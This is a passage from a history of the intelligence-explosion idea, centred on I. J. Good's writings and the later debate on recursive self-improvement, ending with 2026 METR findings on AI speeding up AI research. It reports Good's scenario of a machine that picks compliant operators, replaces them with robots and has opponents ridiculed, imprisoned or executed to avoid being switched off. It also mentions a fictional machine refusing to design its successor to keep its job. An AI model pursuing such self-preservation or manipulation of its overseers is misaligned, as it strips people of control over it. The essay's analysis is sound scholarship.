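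More recently, predictions have been too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

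## I. J. Good on machines that design machines, 1951–1965

Irving John Good, a British statistician, based his forecasts on the possibility of computers designing computers, which none of Simon and Newell's four forecasts covered. He was a strong chess player and had a Cambridge doctorate in mathematics. In 1941 he joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where he worked under Alan Turing and later Max Newman. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he recalled that he and Turing used to discuss machine intelligence and automatic chess there.

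### A machine that does its own programming

In 1951 Good reviewed a book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree told BBC listeners that year that a machine could only do what people knew how to order it to do, but in the book he had left open whether later machines might think for themselves. Good replied that if later machines could do this, those designed before 1948 presumably could too, though less conveniently, because they needed only a suitable program. The program would have to make some random choices, and could do so using random numbers placed in the machine's store.

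Good then suggested that a machine would probably go from being people's intellectual inferior to their superior once it could do its own programming. He gave no argument for this, but the idea has an obvious appeal. People put their ideas into computers by programming them, so a machine that could program itself would no longer depend on people to do it.

A machine can do its own programming badly. Richard Friedberg's machine at IBM was writing programs by 1958, but it took longer than random search would have to find one that copied a single binary digit. Good's threshold therefore makes sense only if the machine programs about as well as people do. He did not say in 1951 that even such a machine would go on to write a better programmer.

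### Learning to learn

Good took that step in a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, which IBM issued the following June. Most of the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is about the brain and the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would form concepts without precise programming. A perceptron had a grid of sensors connected at random to a layer of "association units", which drove a few response units. An experimenter trained it by strengthening the units that had contributed to a correct response.

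Good was interested in Rosenblatt's perceptron but not very impressed by it. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and nobody had properly reported the experiments. There was a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. Good thought this possible, because after enough examples any new square would cover much the same area as some earlier one. He said that one of Rosenblatt's main contributions was to have picked a good name and attracted publicity.

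In the same lecture, Good defined learning for an organization that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. Such an organization learns if experience leads it to change the procedure in ways that tend to improve it. Good called the method for making these changes a procedure of type II. If experience also tends to improve that method, the organization is doing type II learning, "and so on" to higher types.

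A Go-playing machine like Turing's learns in the ordinary sense when it starts choosing moves that have worked before more often. Type II learning occurs if the machine then detects that its early games are misleading and starts to count recent games double.

Type II learning is recursive self-improvement by a learning loop, and Good's definition is more exact than anything Turing wrote about it. To learn this way, a machine must recognize when it has made an improvement, but the definition doesn't explain how. Good called this an important question. He could answer it for points that fall into clusters, using a formula that measures how well a classification separates them. For most other problems, he thought a machine would need some measure of how simple a hypothesis is, and that even a poor measure would help.

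Higher types of learning also need more evidence. If the machine must play 100 games to compare two ways of learning, and must make 100 such comparisons to judge how well it chooses between ways of learning, that judgment takes 10,000 games. Good did not discuss this requirement. Nor did he connect type II learning with the explosion he described at the end of the lecture, which came from machines designing machines.

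### The "explosion" of 1958

Good's guess for the time needed to develop a really useful artificial brain was 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. That makes

20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13 years to 20 × 1.5 = 30 years,

or roughly 1972 to 1989. The forecast had a condition attached, which is easy to miss. It applied only if somebody built such a brain within the next hundred years, and Good thought this merely "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He also did not say how sure he was of the range. If he gave a 60% chance to the hundred years and a two-thirds chance to the range, he was giving only a 40% chance that the brain would arrive between 1972 and 1989.

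Good mentioned the vast number of neurons in the human cortex, which he put at five billion, as a reason to doubt his forecast. In its favour, he argued that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, as well as small, cheap and more reliable. He added that people could direct their own selection intelligently, whereas evolution had been blind and wasteful, and that programs on ordinary computers had already had limited success. He expected the eventual machine to combine an ordinary computer, for the kinds of thinking that people had fully analysed, with partly random networks for the rest.

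Good said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", it could design an even better one, and that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat connects the origin of the idea of an intelligence explosion with talks that Good gave in 1962. The lecture shows that Good had the design loop nearly four years before those talks and lacked only the name.

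Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. Von Neumann had used the same phrase for the point at which machines could build more complicated machines. Good meant something closer to a threshold of usefulness, but he did not define the term or say how short the transition would be.

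He therefore argued that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. They would get used to moderately clever programs before any brain-like machine reached the critical size.

Good's idea is sensible, but the same work could make the explosion happen sooner. Suppose machines would otherwise reach the critical size in 1980, and simulation produces useful programs from 1970. People then have ten years to adapt. If what researchers learn from those programs lets machines reach the critical size in 1973, people have only three. Good's advice holds if society learns more from early programs about living with intelligent machines than engineers learn about building them, and he offered no reason to expect that.

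### From a lizard to Newton

By 1962 Good had a rough plan for developing a machine that could design another. He described it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for an anthology of speculations that he edited. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, he noted, but only about a million of those years had been in human form. He concluded that most of the work had gone into producing much simpler animals, and that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard", an animal that could not play draughts at all.

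After that, the steps would be:

1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the cost of the lizard.
2. Spend a small percentage more and get the baby Newton, or better.
3. Educate it and teach it how it was made.
4. Ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

Good expected an "explosive" development in science at this stage, meaning one far faster than any before. In a note he referred readers to the 1958 lecture and to his review of Hartree. He predicted that medicine would make great advances every month. The machines would also have to advise on problems they had caused, such as overpopulation after the end of disease and unemployment caused by cheap robots.

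The second step is the weak one. Although Newton's brain and education came at the end of a long process, the time evolution took is a poor guide to how much effort an engineer would need. Evolution was not directed at producing mathematicians, and most of those billions of years may have gone into developing cells, digestion and limbs. The last stage may also have been quick only because earlier stages had prepared for it in ways that a mechanical lizard would not reproduce.

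Good predicted that "all this" would happen in 1978, 20 years after his lecture. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, transcribes his cost estimate as $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. Good explained that the estimate was so high because the cortex had some ten billion neurons; the middle figure comes to about five cents per neuron.

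Good also considered that the plan might fail if a selfish machine did not want to design its own replacement. In that case, he said, people could let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he conceded that it might have one. In that case, people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The best hope for an explosion in the sciences and arts would then be specially bred men and women, who might break through the ceiling.

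In a note, Good suggested that a brain with too many neurons could be impossible to organize, and so become mentally unbalanced, just as a company or a country can be too large. This might explain why people were not more intelligent, though he preferred other explanations, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy, which is no obstacle for a machine. But if the organizational problem was real, a selfish machine that improved itself by becoming larger would face it too.

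A bracketed editor's note at the end of the essay raised a different objection, that even a very good artificial intelligence might make slow progress on some problems because they are so hard. The note's example was psychical research, which now seems a poor choice, but the objection does not depend on it.

### The argument of 1965

The best-known version of the idea appears in a long paper that Good finished in May 1964, most of it about memory and meaning. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows takes him only a few lines. Written out with its missing step, which is the fourth, it runs:

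1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine can do the same, so an "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

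Good's argument is about what happens after someone builds an ultraintelligent machine. Its first premise only defines such a machine, so it can't show that anyone will build one. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would before the end of the twentieth century. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

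Good gave no separate argument for the doubling, and his own facts about brains make it doubtful that size alone would be enough. He noted in the 1958 lecture that chimpanzees have almost as many cortical neurons as people, and in the 1965 paper that whales have about three times as many, joking that perhaps some whales were ultraintelligent. If we can't infer much about intelligence from these comparisons, we can't infer much from the number of artificial neurons that a given sum will buy. Claude Shannon, whom Muehlhauser quotes, said in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain.

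Good partly anticipated Shannon's point, since he expected the network to learn most of its connections. It would have vast numbers of artificial neurons working in parallel, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters, and an instructor would teach it like a child. He was wrong about the transmitters, but right to favor very large neural networks when most AI researchers were writing programs by hand.

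Good compared the machine with "any man", but no single person designs a computer. IBM employed thousands of people, and a machine could surpass each of them while designing worse computers than they did together. Good's requirement that the machine be "far" better than any one person makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. He could reply that several copies of the machine would outdo the whole group, and in 1962 he had pointed out that machines could exchange ideas much faster than a human committee does by talking. But he expected the first machine to be enormously expensive, and copies would add to the cost.

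**Design and experiment.** The second premise is true, but design also involves finding out what works. Good wrote that people would arrive at the right design for the first machine through "speculation, theory, and experiment". Suppose a new machine takes nine months to think out and a year to build and educate. A designer that thinks a thousand times as fast would cut the total from 21 months to just over 12. To gain much more, it would also have to build and teach faster, or learn to predict results without waiting for them.

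Being better than people at design does not by itself mean that a machine can design something better than itself. A chess program may beat every human player without being able to write a stronger chess program. The step works if one adds a fact Good left unstated, that people designed the first machine. A better designer should then be able to improve on their design.

This repair is quite good, but it has exceptions. People might have found the first design by luck, after thousands of failures, and then the machine would need either similar luck or a better method of search. The first design might also be so close to the limit that hardly anything better exists. Or people might have put in much more effort than the machine can, for example if an industry spent twenty years on the first machine and gave it a month to design the second.

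**How fast the gains follow.** Even if every machine designs a better one, nothing yet says how quickly. Suppose that the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and that each machine does design work 10% faster than the one before it. After ten designs, the newest machine works about 2.6 times as fast as the first. The time this takes depends on how much harder each design is than the last:

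| Extra work in each new design | Time for ten designs |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 years |
| 10% more than the last | 10 years |
| Twice as much as the last | About 480 years |

In the first case, each design takes less time than the one before, so mathematically an unlimited number could be completed within 11 years. In the second, the machines improve exactly as fast as the work gets harder, so a new one appears every year. In the third, the machines keep improving forever, but the improvement hardly amounts to an explosion. All three cases satisfy Good's premises, since each machine is a better designer than its predecessor.

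The outcome of repeated self-improvement depends on whether the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them further. Later models of returns to research address this question, but Good had no estimate of either rate. His word "unquestionably" is fair for the claim that a better designer would produce a better design under favorable conditions, but he applied it to the whole explosion.

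Good argued that the machine could design a better one, which does not mean that it would. In the 1965 paper, he recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to do so because it did not want to lose its job. He answered, much as he had in 1962, that the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The machine would then have no reason to fear losing its job, but people would have to control a single machine that keeps changing while it runs, rather than a series of separate machines that they could inspect one at a time.

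**The proviso about docility.** The last step of Good's argument is circular. People ask the machine how to control it, but they can rely on its answer only if they already control it well enough to get an honest one. This could still work if the first machine was docile and people asked early. But the machine would have to stay docile through each redesign, or find out how to make its successors docile before building them. Barrat observes that people who quote Good's argument usually leave out the proviso that the machine must be docile.

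### Later dates

Good pushed his forecast later over time. In both his lecture and his 1962 essay, the forecast centred on 1978. In 1965 he said only that the machine would probably arrive by 2000, and in 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central date had moved 16 years later over a period of 12 years. All of these dates passed without a machine that met his definition.

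Good's cost estimates also varied widely. In 1965 he reckoned that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per neuron, which was 200 times the middle of his estimate three years earlier. He called these figures guesses, but changes this large suggest that he could infer little from the brain about prices or dates.

### Utopia, extinction and "lemmings"

Good saw the danger from the beginning. In the 1958 lecture, he said that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He did not explain how to do this, or how to make sure each machine passed the aim on to the next.

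In 1962 Good worried about conflict between machines and wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines need not fight. They would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to join into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. The tone is playful, but the hope assumes that machines built by rival governments would prefer merging to defeating each other.

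The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, spending that much is worthwhile if it gives a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

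But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. The calculation then fails, because if a disaster would be as bad as a success would be good, the expected value depends on how much likelier success is than disaster. A tiny chance of success doesn't justify the expense if disaster is equally likely.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, called for an association to deal with the dangers. Passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity* show that he had become more specific about these dangers. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots, and it could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned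 or executed. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

Good also imagined a world in which people had died out and the machines carried on. If the machines were not conscious, it would be a "zombie world", complex but pointless. He gave it a value of zero, which he thought was higher than the value of many human societies, where a few people lived in luxury and most in misery.

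By 1998 Good had become a pessimist. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, which he had written during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that the word "survival" in it should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

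Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is accurate for the first sentence of the 1965 paper but less so for the rest of Good's work. Good had treated extermination as a real possibility for forty years. The change was that he no longer hoped rival countries, or their machines, would cooperate in time.

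## How the cases compare and who influenced whom

In his 1958 lecture, Good made all the claims that Zuse had combined in his suggestion the year before. Others had made only some of them. In the comparison below, "surprise" means that a machine can produce something its maker did not foresee, "superiority" that it can do so better than people, "design" that it can design machines better than people can, and "compounding" that the gains build on one another.

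| Case | Claims | Loop | What grows | Threshold | Speed | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863–72 | Compounding, with people as the inventors | Selection, by people | The powers of machines | None | Far faster than animal evolution | They live like well-kept horses and dogs |
| Campbell, 1932 | All four, in fiction | Design | The intelligence and power of each successor | None | A day for the first new machine | Invaders kill them and the machines live on |
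| Turing, 1947–51 | Surprise, superiority, some compounding | Learning | A machine's methods, including how it learns | Raised as a question | Fast, once machine thinking begins | They try to keep up, and machines take control |
| Von Neumann, 1948–53 | Compounding, of complication only | Copying with heritable changes; selection left for later | Complication | Yes, perhaps millions of parts | Not stated | Not discussed |
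| Zuse, 1941–57 | Superiority | Production | The stock of machines | The smallest workshop that can make all its own machines | Not stated | They plant factories and supply them |
| Ashby, 1952–56 | Surprise, superiority | None; one machine sorts random variations | The selection a person can command | None | Depends on whether partial success shows | They set the test for success |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Surprise, superiority | None | The range of problems programs can handle | None | Ten years | Machines come to match the range of their minds |
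| Good, 1951–65 | All four | Design, and separately learning | Machine intelligence | Yes, but undefined | A very short transition | Utopia or extermination |

Only Campbell and Good describe the whole design loop, and Campbell was writing fiction. Magazine writers had been using the idea since Fowler Wright's "Automata" in 1929. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin give a later example, Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), in which killer robots become too dangerous for their designers to go near, are left to build themselves, and start designing their own offspring. Taylor and Dorin know of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines. Their survey ends before Good's lecture, but including it would hardly change their conclusion, since Good described the loop in a few sentences and gave no model of how it would run.

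Turing described machines that learn, but went no further. Von Neumann described machines that copy themselves and build more complicated machines, and Zuse described workshops that multiply, but neither man described a machine that designs. Ashby, Simon and Newell predicted that machines would outdo people, but their predictions did not depend on recursive self-improvement, because people would go on building the machines.

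The bold claims seldom came with good evidence. Von Neumann came closest to a proof, but it was about construction, not invention. Zuse's claim about machines that invent takes up only a few lines at the end of a speech. Apart from Campbell, who was writing fiction, nobody who expected machines to improve one another estimated how fast they would do it. Good's dates were for the arrival of the first ultraintelligent machine. Edward Moore used a doubling time, but for artificial plants that would reproduce without improving. Simon and Newell set a deadline, but for progress they expected programmers to make.

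Most of these writers also said little about control. Taylor and Dorin found that, among the older works they reviewed, only Čapek's *R.U.R.* dealt at any length with whether people could control how robots reproduce. Most of the others treated the rise of intelligent machines as inevitable. Moore and Good were exceptions. Moore advised against letting his plants evolve, and Good wanted to give machines the aim of serving people, but neither worked out the details.

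### The critical size

Turing, von Neumann and Good all used an analogy from nuclear physics. In a ball of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and some of them escape through the surface. Doubling the radius gives eight times the volume, where neutrons are produced, but only four times the surface, where they are lost. At some size production overtakes loss, and above that size the reaction grows by itself. The argument requires something that multiplies, a loss that limits it, and a reason why multiplication outpaces loss as size increases.

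In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply. He did not explain why a larger or faster machine should get more new ideas from each old one, and he did not claim that the comparison was more than an analogy.

Von Neumann argued that a machine below his critical size has no room for the constructor, copier and controller it needs to reproduce. His threshold is therefore less like a reactor's than like the one in Zuse's workshop, where a set of machines without a coil winder can't copy itself, however many lathes it has. Crossing such a threshold makes a new activity possible but doesn't make it speed up, so the word "explosive" in von Neumann's lecture comes more from the reactor comparison than from his argument.

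Good took the term "critical size" from physics and used it for the size at which a machine becomes useful. He applied it only to brain-like machines and gave no reason why they should have such a threshold when ordinary programs do not, so the idea remains a guess.

Von Neumann, Turing and Good may not have taken the nuclear image from one another. Von Neumann used it in a December 1949 lecture that was not published until 1966, and in the version he published in 1951 he wrote only of "a certain minimum level". Turing's paper came out in October 1950. Reactors and bombs were in the news, so each could easily have thought of the image alone. Good could have found it in Turing's paper or in a newspaper.

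### Who read whom

Von Neumann's links to the others are the clearest. He modelled his constructor on Turing's universal machine. In 1952 McCulloch described von Neumann's proposal and named him. Kemeny wrote from von Neumann's lectures and manuscript by arrangement with him, and Moore started from his design. Notes to *From Idea to Reality* add some smaller links. In 1955 Homer Jacobson, who later built the reproducing trains, referred to mechanical models "conceived, in rather abstract terms, by von Neumann". In 1959 the biophysicist Harold Morowitz said Jacobson had inspired his own design, whose parts floated in water.

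Nearly all of these people took up self-reproduction, but only McCulloch added learning, in a single sentence, and this line of influence does not lead to Good. The evidence for earlier influences on von Neumann is weaker. In 1976, Ulam recalled discussing with the mathematician Stanisław Mazur, in Lwów in 1929 or 1930, whether automata could replicate themselves from a supply of inert material. Ulam may have passed the question on to von Neumann, but he gave this account more than 45 years after the discussion.

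Butler's influence is documented in two cases. E. M. Forster acknowledged it in his work, which includes "The Machine Stops" (1909), a story about people who live underground in the care of a machine that repairs itself until the part that does the repairs breaks down. Turing listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, as Gonçalves points out, and named *Erewhon* in a radio talk a year later.

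Butler's influence on Turing is harder to establish. Turing's mother remembered his fondness for *Erewhon* and thought that it had "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. But when Turing mentioned the book, he may have been teasing critics like Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk. In June 1949 Trethowan had written to The Times urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research, and had brought up the Erewhonians' precautions against their machines.

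Gonçalves also compares the imitation game with a passage from Butler's *Unconscious Memory* (1880) about a toy mouse so elaborate that people would at first take it for a live one. Turing could have encountered the idea through his close friend Nicholas Furbank, who published a biography of Butler in 1948, the year he and Turing met. The link is plausible but rests on a resemblance. Turing's debt to Butler is clearest in the picture of machines taking control. His mechanism for improvement, learning, did not come from *Erewhon*, where machines improve because people select them.

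Zuse could not have taken the idea of the self-reproducing workshop from von Neumann, Moore or Dick, because his notes date from 1941 and all three wrote later. The notes are weaker evidence about where he got the idea of machines that invent, which he described in 1957. By then he could have read Turing's 1950 paper and the articles by Kemeny and Moore. He could also have thought of such machines himself, since he remembered thinking during the war about computers that design structures.

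Good's 1958 lecture shows that he knew of programs that played checkers and chess and proved theorems. He cited Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* and a paper by McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and repeated Norbert Wiener's remark in conversation that some of McCulloch and Pitts's work was based on Wiener's own unpublished ideas. But Good cited Ashby for the idea that a brain's wiring might start out partly random, and did not mention in that passage a machine that outdoes its designer. The citation therefore does not by itself show that he took that idea from Ashby.

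When Good wrote about explosive progress in 1962, he pointed readers to his own lecture and his 1951 review of Hartree. Turing probably influenced him too, since the two had talked about machine intelligence during the war. Turing's fullest account of learning to learn did not appear in print until 1959, so before the lecture Good could have known it only from conversation or the radio. How much of the design loop they discussed is unknown. Science fiction is another plausible source, because Good later recalled a story about a machine that refused to design its successor. That is not the plot of Campbell's "The Last Evolution", and a link from Campbell to Good would be speculation.

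The evidence of influence is weakest for Simon and Newell. Ashby spoke at the Dartmouth workshop the same summer that participants discussed the Logic Theorist, but the 1957 forecasts show no obvious influence from the homeostat.

### The trouble with precursors

Historians of political thought have a well-known warning about looking for precursors, usually traced to Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). Skinner argued that historians who know how a doctrine turned out look for it in older books, find a phrase that resembles it, and give the author some of the credit. His example was Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer whose remarks about a ruler's executive role led modern scholars to argue over whether he had a doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought the debate meaningless, because the history on which that doctrine drew was written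 some two centuries after Marsilius died, so he could not have meant to contribute to it. Skinner also objected to saying that an author failed to reach an idea, since people can fail only at what they were trying to do.

The warning applies to von Neumann. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser writes that von Neumann "came very close to articulating" the intelligence explosion, which makes it sound as if he had been heading there. A comment under the timeline goes further and suggests that von Neumann may have been the first to talk explicitly about machines that create machines "more intelligent than themselves". But the passage in question is about machines that are less or more *complicated*, which the commenter has read as a claim about intelligence.

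Unlike Marsilius, von Neumann could have meant the later idea. He knew about computers and chain reactions, and would have understood Good's argument at once if someone had put it to him. But in his lectures he was answering a question about complication, and he answered it well. Historians who treat the lectures as almost reaching Good's argument give him too little credit.

The warning hardly applies to reading an intelligence explosion into Good's 1958 lecture. The lecture already contains the design loop and the word "explosion", and Good would have accepted the description, since he referred back to the lecture himself. The case for his 1951 review is weaker, because the review mentions no further rounds of improvement. Good also pointed back to the review, but authors can read a later idea into their own early work as easily as historians can.

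Skinner drew a more radical conclusion, that there are no perennial problems, only particular people's answers to their own questions. Robert Lamb criticizes Skinner's method in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*. Skinner's conclusion seems too strong for questions about machines. Whether a machine can build one more complicated than itself is the same question now as in 1948. Whether von Neumann's answer is right and his construction works doesn't depend on what he hoped to do with them, though his intentions do matter when somebody claims that he believed in an intelligence explosion.

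### Two ways of telling the story

Muehlhauser's timeline lists ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, each under the date of an early statement. It leaves out arguments that only concern whether AI is possible or when it will come, and it does not include Zuse, Ashby, Simon or Newell. The headings use later vocabulary: "existential risk" for Butler's 1863 letter, and "perverse instantiation" for a 1947 novelette by Jack Williamson about machines that protect people so thoroughly that they lobotomize anyone who resists. These headings make the list easy to use, but they can lead readers into the mistake Skinner described.

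Muehlhauser writes that the ideas changed gradually as they passed from person to person. A list of dates can't show this, because the dates would be the same whether or not each author had read the one before. In the comments, he hopes the history will help people estimate how often such ideas arise independently, which would require evidence of who read whom. Another commenter complains that the list omits skeptics, and someone replies that nobody has named any from before 1993. Arthur Samuel, who answered Wiener in 1960, would be a fair candidate.

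Taylor and Dorin organize their history around whether people can design machines that reproduce and evolve as organisms do, and what would follow if they could. Their history therefore includes Zuse, Marshall and the builders of wooden blocks, but gives the design loop a minor place. They pay more attention to what each author was trying to do. But they also write in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that Butler, Wright, Campbell and Dick "strongly foreshadow" today's interest in a technological singularity, and they call the whole history a conversation of more than 150 years. Some of the people they include, however, such as Marshall in the 1860s and Zuse in 1941, had almost no audience.

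Taylor and Dorin's account is the better guide to influence, partly because they keep correcting it. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) adds several authors whom the book had missed. The most important is John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor who promised in 1833 that machines could free everyone from work within ten years. Etzler's machines would make more of the same machines, along with the moulds for casting their parts, and he assumed their number would grow tenfold every year. At that rate one machine becomes a billion in nine years, while Moore's plants, doubling annually, would need thirty.

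Thousands of people in England paid to join Etzler's society, which sent more than 200 settlers to Venezuela in the 1840s. At least 23 of them died, and the venture collapsed. His work then became so obscure that Moore and Zuse probably never heard of it. Moore proposed the production loop for magnesium more than 120 years after the loop first appeared in print.

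## The later debate on recursive self-improvement

Good never modelled how an intelligence explosion would proceed, and such models remained scarce for decades. In 2010 Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological speedup and found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and proposes treating Good's argument as a problem about investment. A machine uses its intelligence to improve that intelligence, and the outcome depends on how much each improvement adds to its ability to make the next one.

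### Do the gains compound or fade?

The philosopher David Chalmers published a long paper on Good's argument in 2010, in which he named the premise the argument depends on most. His "proportionality thesis" is that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose each machine can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the newest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first. If each percentage gain is smaller than the last, the thesis fails and the machines' intelligence may level off.

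Nobody has a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means anything exact, and the thesis leaves out time. One way round both problems is to measure ability by how much research a machine does in a month. Imagine a laboratory whose AI systems do all the research, and suppose they take 12 months to double their own ability. They then work twice as fast, but they have used up the easiest improvements. If the second doubling needs 1.4 times as much work as the first, it takes 1.4/2 = 0.7 times as long. If the pattern continues, the time for all the doublings together is

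12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + … = 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

If each doubling instead needs 2.4 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.2 times as long. Ten doublings, which make the systems about a thousand times as capable, then take 26 years instead of 39 months. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it needs more than twice as much.

No real process could fit unlimited doublings into 40 months, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs and signals take time to cross a chip. The practical question is how capable the systems become before the doublings slow down.

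Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In the "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. A machine that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself might get back 3 units, the base-10 logarithm of 1,000. If it puts those 3 units in as well, it gets back log₁₀ 1,003, or about 3.0013. A third round adds almost nothing. In many searches in computer science, each equal step forward similarly takes several times as much computing as the last.

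Yudkowsky attributes the second possibility, "intelligence combustion", roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown more or less exponentially for decades without exploding. A single AI would be tiny compared with more than seven billion people, so progress in AI would come mostly from the whole economy rather than from one machine improving itself. Growth would speed up gradually as AI got cheaper and took over more of the work, but Hanson still predicted that the world economy would eventually double in between a month and a year.

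Yudkowsky defends the third possibility, an explosion. He points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to get drastically harder to improve. Farming, science and computers also brought large gains, although people could not use those gains to make their brains bigger or faster. A machine could use such gains to increase its own size or speed.

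Both arguments extrapolate from processes that differ from the one in dispute. The economy Hanson studied grew while human brains stayed much the same, a condition that machines might change. Yudkowsky's evolutionary record shows how long natural selection took, which is a poor guide to how much effort an engineer would need. It was a poor guide for Good too, when he used it to plan his mechanical lizard. Yudkowsky knew that the evidence was thin. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns so that historical evidence could at least rule some out.

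### A doubled pace

Staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

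The published evidence rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

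Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Outsiders can't easily assess this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

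AI was therefore probably helping to make better AI, which is the first part of recursive self-improvement. But a doubled pace does not prove that the gains compound, because a tool that made researchers twice as fast and never improved would also double the pace. The gains compound only if each new generation of models raises the pace again. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

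Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also thought that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is met when AI has plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

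The blogger Linch argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that a twofold speedup understates how much AI is helping, because AI speeds up only the research work and does not directly supply more chips or data. Research also has steep diminishing returns. If progress rises with the square root of the work, for example, doubling the pace takes four times as much work. The steeper the diminishing returns, the more AI must already be contributing, and the less a further contribution of the same size is likely to add.

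### Is there a threshold?

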